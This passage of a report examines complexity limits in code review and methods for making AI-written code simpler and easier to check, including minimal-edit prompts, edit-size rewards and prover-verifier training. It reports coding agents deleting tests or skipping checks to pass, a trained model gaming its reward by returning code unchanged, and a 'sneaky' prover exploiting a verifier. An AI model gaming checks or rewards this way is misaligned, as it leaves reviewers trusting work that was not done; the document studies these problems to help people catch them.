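Longer functions usually have more branches, so a complexity limit may work mainly as an indirect limit on length. Improta and colleagues found that most of the link between complexity and defects disappeared once they controlled for lines of code. Watson and McCabe's own collection of case studies includes similar evidence from Schneidewind, who examined 112 procedures, 31 of which had known errors. A cut-off at a complexity of 3 correctly identified 21 of those 31 and 75 of the 81 without errors. Schneidewind also found a useful cut-off at 15 lines and concluded that either measure would do. Both cut-offs are far below the usual limits of 10 for complexity and 60 for lines.

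Other evidence is mixed. At Digital Equipment Corporation, later corrections to the code correlated more strongly with its complexity than with its length. The link was clear among modules above a complexity of 12 and weak or absent below that, which would support a limit in roughly McCabe's range. But *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found no statistical relation between cyclomatic complexity and defects in a widely used scientific library.

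These studies examine where flaws occur. A limit could still help reviewers by making existing flaws easier to find, but there too the evidence is stronger for size than for branching. A team that wants only one automatic limit would therefore do better to limit the number of lines. A complexity limit is still a useful supplement, because authors can meet a line limit by squeezing several conditions onto one line, which doesn't lower cyclomatic complexity.

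### Meeting the limit without simplifying the code

A measure tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target, a tendency often called Goodhart's law. Suppose a function has 14 decision points, which gives it a complexity of 15. If its author splits it into two functions with seven decision points each, both have a complexity of 8 and pass the limit of 10. The reader still has to follow 14 decisions, and now has to jump between two functions to do it.

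McCabe wanted programmers to split functions that were over the limit, so splitting isn't cheating in itself. It helps when each piece does one job that a reader can understand separately. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, tells authors to build small units that people can test and review independently, but not to over-design abstractions. An automated check can enforce small units but can't easily detect excessive abstraction.

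Watson and McCabe describe a more blatant case. One developer thought the metric was unfair to functions that choose among many options, and began dividing each function's complexity by the number of options. Adding a ten-way choice that did nothing to a function with a complexity of 90 would raise its real complexity to 99, but its "modified" complexity would fall to 9.9 because the total is divided by ten.

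Coding agents may make this problem worse, because an agent can keep editing until its code passes and may settle for the easiest edit that works. GitHub warns that some agents respond to a failed check by removing tests or skipping the check, and it tells reviewers to block any change that weakens the project's checks without an explicit justification. A complexity budget needs the same protection, or an agent could raise the limit in the settings file.

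*NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development* criticizes Holzmann's length rule, arguing that a limit should apply to the amount of code a programmer has to read and comprehend at once rather than to each function. The layered fee calculator supports this objection. Its longest function has four lines, but a reader has to follow seven functions to work out one fee. Holzmann would presumably reply that a tool can count the lines in a function but can't easily measure how much a reader needs to understand.

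His rules also partly guard against needless splitting. The code must average at least two assertions per function, not counting assertions that can never fail. The plain fee function therefore needs two, and the layered version, with its nine tiny functions, needs 18. An author who has to think of 18 useful assertions might well decide to write fewer functions.

### Splitting a change, and allowing exceptions

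Authors can meet a limit on the size of a change by splitting the same code into several changes. Di Biase and colleagues found no sign that splitting helped reviewers find more flaws. A cap on open pull requests, like Kilo Code's, at least stops an author from submitting ten 100-line parts at once. A budget helps reviewers more if it leads authors to delete unnecessary code, but the size of the resulting changes doesn't show whether they deleted code or split it.

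Splitting can also separate code that reviewers need to see together. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that changes at Salesforce regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest changes levelled off or fell, which they interpret as a sign that reviewers no longer engaged with the code. Salesforce responded with a tool that groups related edits, such as a new calculation on the server and the part of the user interface that displays it. The paper doesn't report whether reviewers missed fewer flaws with the tool.

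Some changes have to add complexity. *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (2021) found that bug fixes tend to make code more complex by the usual metrics, which makes sense because a fix often adds a case the original author forgot. If the shop's price-lookup function already has a complexity of 10, adding code for when the carrier's website is down would push it over the limit. A strict check might then lead the author to leave out the error handling, making the code simpler but worse because it couldn't handle the outage.

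Limits on the size of a change also need exceptions. According to a note on Google's testing blog, some features are unsafe when half-finished, and changing one argument of a widely used function may require edits to dozens of files. Such a change can still have a single purpose.

Exceptions can weaken a limit if they are too easy to get. Watson and McCabe defend McCabe's exemption for `case` statements only where the code in each branch is simple. A written explanation for exceeding the limit used to take the author some effort, but an AI model can produce a plausible one in seconds, so its existence now proves very little. An explanation is more useful if the author names the simpler version they tried and the requirement it failed to meet.

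### Flaws before and after a limit

The best test of a complexity budget would be to count the flaws that get past review before and after a team adopts one, ideally comparing the results with those of similar teams without a budget. A search found no such study, though one may exist.

The closest case that Watson and McCabe describe is a project at Stratus Computer, where engineers redesigned the software that controlled the company's tape drives. The new version was much less complex, and fewer than five serious or critical errors appeared in the year after its release, a large improvement. But the engineers rewrote the software rather than introducing a complexity limit, and they may also have fixed old errors and applied what they had learned from the first version.

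The evidence for automated checks in general is somewhat better. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports on 14 projects at one organisation, where checking code without running it reduced the defects left after testing from 1.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 lines. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of earlier research, links automatically building and testing changes to fewer reported defects. However, those checks look for errors directly, while a complexity limit only restricts code in which errors might be hard to see.

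If bug reports fell after a team adopted a complexity budget, the team would be better off, but the fall would not prove that the budget had helped reviewers. Authors might have made fewer mistakes because the code was simpler.

### What developers find helpful

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers reported which of 14 strategies they had used or seen and picked the two they considered most helpful.

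| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to check their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Require a change to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

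Authors can do the self-check by hand or with an AI review tool. One interviewee thought authors should have to do it before asking for a colleague's time "to review the code the robot wrote". LLVM requires contributors to read all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to read it. Self-checks could also catch redundancy and unrequested additions, which a limit on branching misses, if the author knows the project well enough.

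Size and complexity limits ranked much lower, perhaps partly because fewer respondents had encountered them. Newman and colleagues caution that strategies developers find helpful aren't necessarily effective. Reviewers have a reason to like a strategy that gives more of the work to authors, and the survey didn't measure whether it helped them catch more flaws.

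## Requiring simpler code from the model

A complexity budget catches excess code only after the author has written it. A team can also ask for simpler code in the prompt, before the model starts work. Alternatively, one model can solve the task and another can rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Developers can also train a model to write simpler code by rewarding output that is smaller or easier to check.

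### What the AI companies advise

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic suggests instructing the model not to tidy the code around a bug fix, write helper functions for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future requirements. The instruction ends: "The right amount of complexity is the minimum needed for the current task." A model that followed this instruction would not write the layered fee calculator.

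Newer models still need some limits. Claude Opus 5 can add steps that nobody requested, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. OpenAI (2025) warned that GPT-5.2 may write more code than a minimal interface design needs, and suggested the instruction "Implement EXACTLY and ONLY what the user requests". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra's code as better than its predecessors', but still recommends telling the model to reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary layers. Telling the model to reuse code is meant to reduce redundancy, which most complexity limits miss.

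These guides are credible evidence that the problem exists, since neither company gains by admitting it. They don't report how often the models overbuild or how much the instructions help.

Adding rules can also backfire. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for its newer models. Some of the rules conflicted with users' requests, and a blanket rule against long comments was wrong for very complex code. Anthropic replaced that rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. It doesn't say whether those evaluations measured complexity. Matching the surrounding code is poor advice if that code is already needlessly complex.

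### Asking for a minimal edit

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) contains the best test of an instruction. The researchers put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked AI models to repair them. Because the researchers had made the bugs, they knew the smallest fix for each task, which was a single token (a name, symbol or number) in half of them.

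One prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The researchers measured how much of the function each repair changed beyond the known fix:

excess edit = share of tokens the model changed − share the smallest fix changes

Suppose a function has 100 tokens. If the smallest fix replaces one token and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. The researchers calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests.

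Across 50 model configurations, the added words cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. Repairs also added 26.6% less cognitive complexity, and the share that passed all the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort had the largest drop in excess, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed.

The instruction reduced over-editing, but about two thirds of the average excess remained. In one task that needed only a one-line change, GPT-5.4 had deleted five lines and added 60 under the ordinary prompt. Both versions passed the same five tests.

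Zhu and colleagues also asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs. When the developers reached a verdict, they judged the repair with the smaller excess easier to review 94.8% of the time. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with added cognitive complexity. These results support using edit size as a measure of the reviewer's work, but the developers were rating the repairs rather than looking for flaws in them.

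Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *CROCODIL*. They had Olmo3 7B, a small open model, edit Rust functions written by five AI models, with changes based on real pull requests. A strict prompt told it to change only what the task required and listed things to leave alone, such as variable names. Compared with the ordinary prompt, this made edits slightly smaller on code from three of the five models and larger on code from the other two. The share of edits that passed every test rose in three cases and fell in two.

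Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't solve the problem. That is too strong a conclusion from testing one prompt on one small model, which failed most of the tasks with or without the instruction. Small models did respond to the instruction in the Python experiment, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The tasks may matter more, because restoring one wrong token is easier than adding new behaviour, and a model that can't work out how to add the behaviour can hardly identify which lines need to change.

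Minimal edits also don't always produce simple code. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.7 added pairs of branches to its main function. Each pair could have been a small edit, whereas replacing them all with a helper function would have been a large one. An instruction to preserve existing code therefore suits bug fixes but could make a growing program worse. Zhu and colleagues limited their experiment to local repairs because restructuring and new features may justify a broader rewrite.

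### Training a model to make smaller edits

Both groups also trained models to edit less. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. A repair that failed the tests received a reward of −0.2, and one that passed received 0.1 minus its excess edit. A correct repair with an excess edit of 0.05 therefore received 0.05, while one with an excess edit of 0.4 received −0.3, which is lower than the reward for failing the tests.

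They then tested the model on kinds of bug it had not seen in training, and compared this reward with two others.

| What the reward measured | Repairs that passed | Excess edit | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |

The correctness-only reward produced repairs that worked but were bulky, as expected. More surprisingly, the model added more cognitive complexity when the reward included that metric than when it covered only correctness. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the metric is too coarse for small repairs. The result is another reason to be cautious about training directly on a complexity metric.

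The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the smallest fixes, it repaired 93% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of the unfamiliar ones. Its score on a general coding test also fell by almost half, while the model trained by reinforcement learning kept its score.

Zhong and colleagues multiplied a score for working code by a score for small edits:

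reward = test score × 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)

D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). D_developer is D for the human developer's edit, which is used to estimate how much change the task needs. The test score is 0.2 if the code builds, plus up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old function already passed and up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old function failed.

This training roughly halved Olmo3's edits. The share that passed every test rose on code from four of the five models and fell on Olmo3's own code. But Olmo3 returned the function unchanged in about 20% of cases and often skipped required renames.

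The formula helps explain why. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1 / 1.33, or about 0.75. If the old function still builds, returning it untouched earns about 0.6, because it keeps the points for building and for the old tests and loses almost nothing for size. A correct edit with 50% more characters and lines than the developer's earns only 0.57, so the model would score higher by changing nothing. A reviewer of such a model's work should therefore check that the change does everything the task required, as well as look for unrequested additions.

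### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check

A small edit may still be hard to check, so another approach is to reward legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems instead of code. Training runs in rounds, with a strong model, the prover, writing solutions and a much weaker model, the verifier, judging whether they are correct.

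1. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the mixture and train a new verifier on it.

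Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts all its solutions, while no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn to resist them. A prover that isn't rewarded for correctness can exploit those weaknesses instead of solving the problems. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy eventually fell below 20% in many runs.

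The researchers then tested whether solutions that a weak model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people at most 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. As that training went on, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

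People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the model before training, and the prover solved many more problems than that model had. However, it solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right and the prover trained only for correctness got about 80%.

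This is the most direct evidence that training can make a model's work easier for people to check. It also shows that training can make work harder to check even without rewarding human approval, which was the kind of training Wen and colleagues examined. But because of the time limit, the experiment mainly tested hurried readers. People with ten minutes per solution might have done well with either prover. Accuracy also counts both wrongly rejected and wrongly approved solutions as errors, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a lower false approval rate.

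The method may be harder to apply to code. Each school problem has one known answer, which a program can compare with the prover's. For code, the nearest equivalent is a set of tests. If the tests miss a flaw, training would label the flawed program correct, and the verifier would learn to accept it. A school problem is also self-contained, unlike most code changes.

### A separate model for the rewriting

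Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to make its solution legible. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it fixed. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and penalized it for changing the answer. As in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers.

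The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3% right. That gap may overstate the benefit of a separate translator, because the prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax.

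They left human evaluation to future work, so the experiment shows that rewriting can preserve correctness, but not that people find the result easier to check. They observed that the translations were generally shorter and better structured. A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, and about 43% of the translations still gave a wrong answer. A reviewer would benefit only if the translation made those mistakes easier to see.

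A mathematical explanation can differ from the way the solver found the answer, as long as the answer is right, but when code is rewritten for review, the project should run the rewritten version. If it runs the original instead, any difference between the two versions goes unreviewed. The team also has to test the rewritten version again.

### Checking the simpler version

Shorter code can be harder to read, as with the one-line delivery-fee function. This even denser version charges the same fees when `express` is `True` or `False`:

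```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    return (5, 0, 10, 10)[2 * express + (total >= 50)]
```

This version has no `if`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1. But the reader has to work out that the expression in square brackets selects one of four fees, and that Python treats `True` as 1 and `False` as 0. If a caller passes the text "yes" for `express`, the plain version charges 10 euros and this one stops with an error. OpenAI's instruction for GPT-6.2 rules out dense one-liners as a substitute for simplicity, and treats compressed expressions as too complex if they contain many conditions or hidden assumptions. A reviewer should be able to state the fee for all four combinations of order size and delivery type without running the code, and should confirm what values the callers pass.

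A tidy rewrite can also do something different from the original. Suppose a model replaces the layered calculator with this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 10 if express else 5
```

The rewrite is clear and short, but an express order of 60 euros now ships free instead of costing 10. Tests with a standard order of 30 euros, a standard order of 60 and an express order of 30 would all pass. In the Python experiment, GPT-5.5 labeled about 35% of 530 working repairs with very large edits as changing something like the function's outputs or side effects. The reviewer needs to see both versions run on the same inputs, including combinations of conditions and an order of exactly 50 euros. She also needs to know whether any other file uses the classes that the rewrite removed.

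The hardest case is a model that leaves out a necessary check to keep the code simple. Anthropic suggests instructing Claude not to add error handling or validation "for scenarios that can't happen", and to validate only where data enters the system, such as user input. This addresses a real problem, since 64% of the 530 heavily edited repairs added broad checks or fallbacks. But whether something can happen depends on the rest of the project. For example, a fee function doesn't need to reject negative totals if the checkout page already does, but it will need to if somebody later adds a page for telephone orders without that check.

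Reviewers can also easily overlook a missing check, as most did with the unchecked number of holiday days. For each check that a simpler version omits, the reviewer should therefore ask which input the check would have stopped and what stops that input now. If the author says another part of the program stops it, a test can confirm this by sending the bad input through that part.
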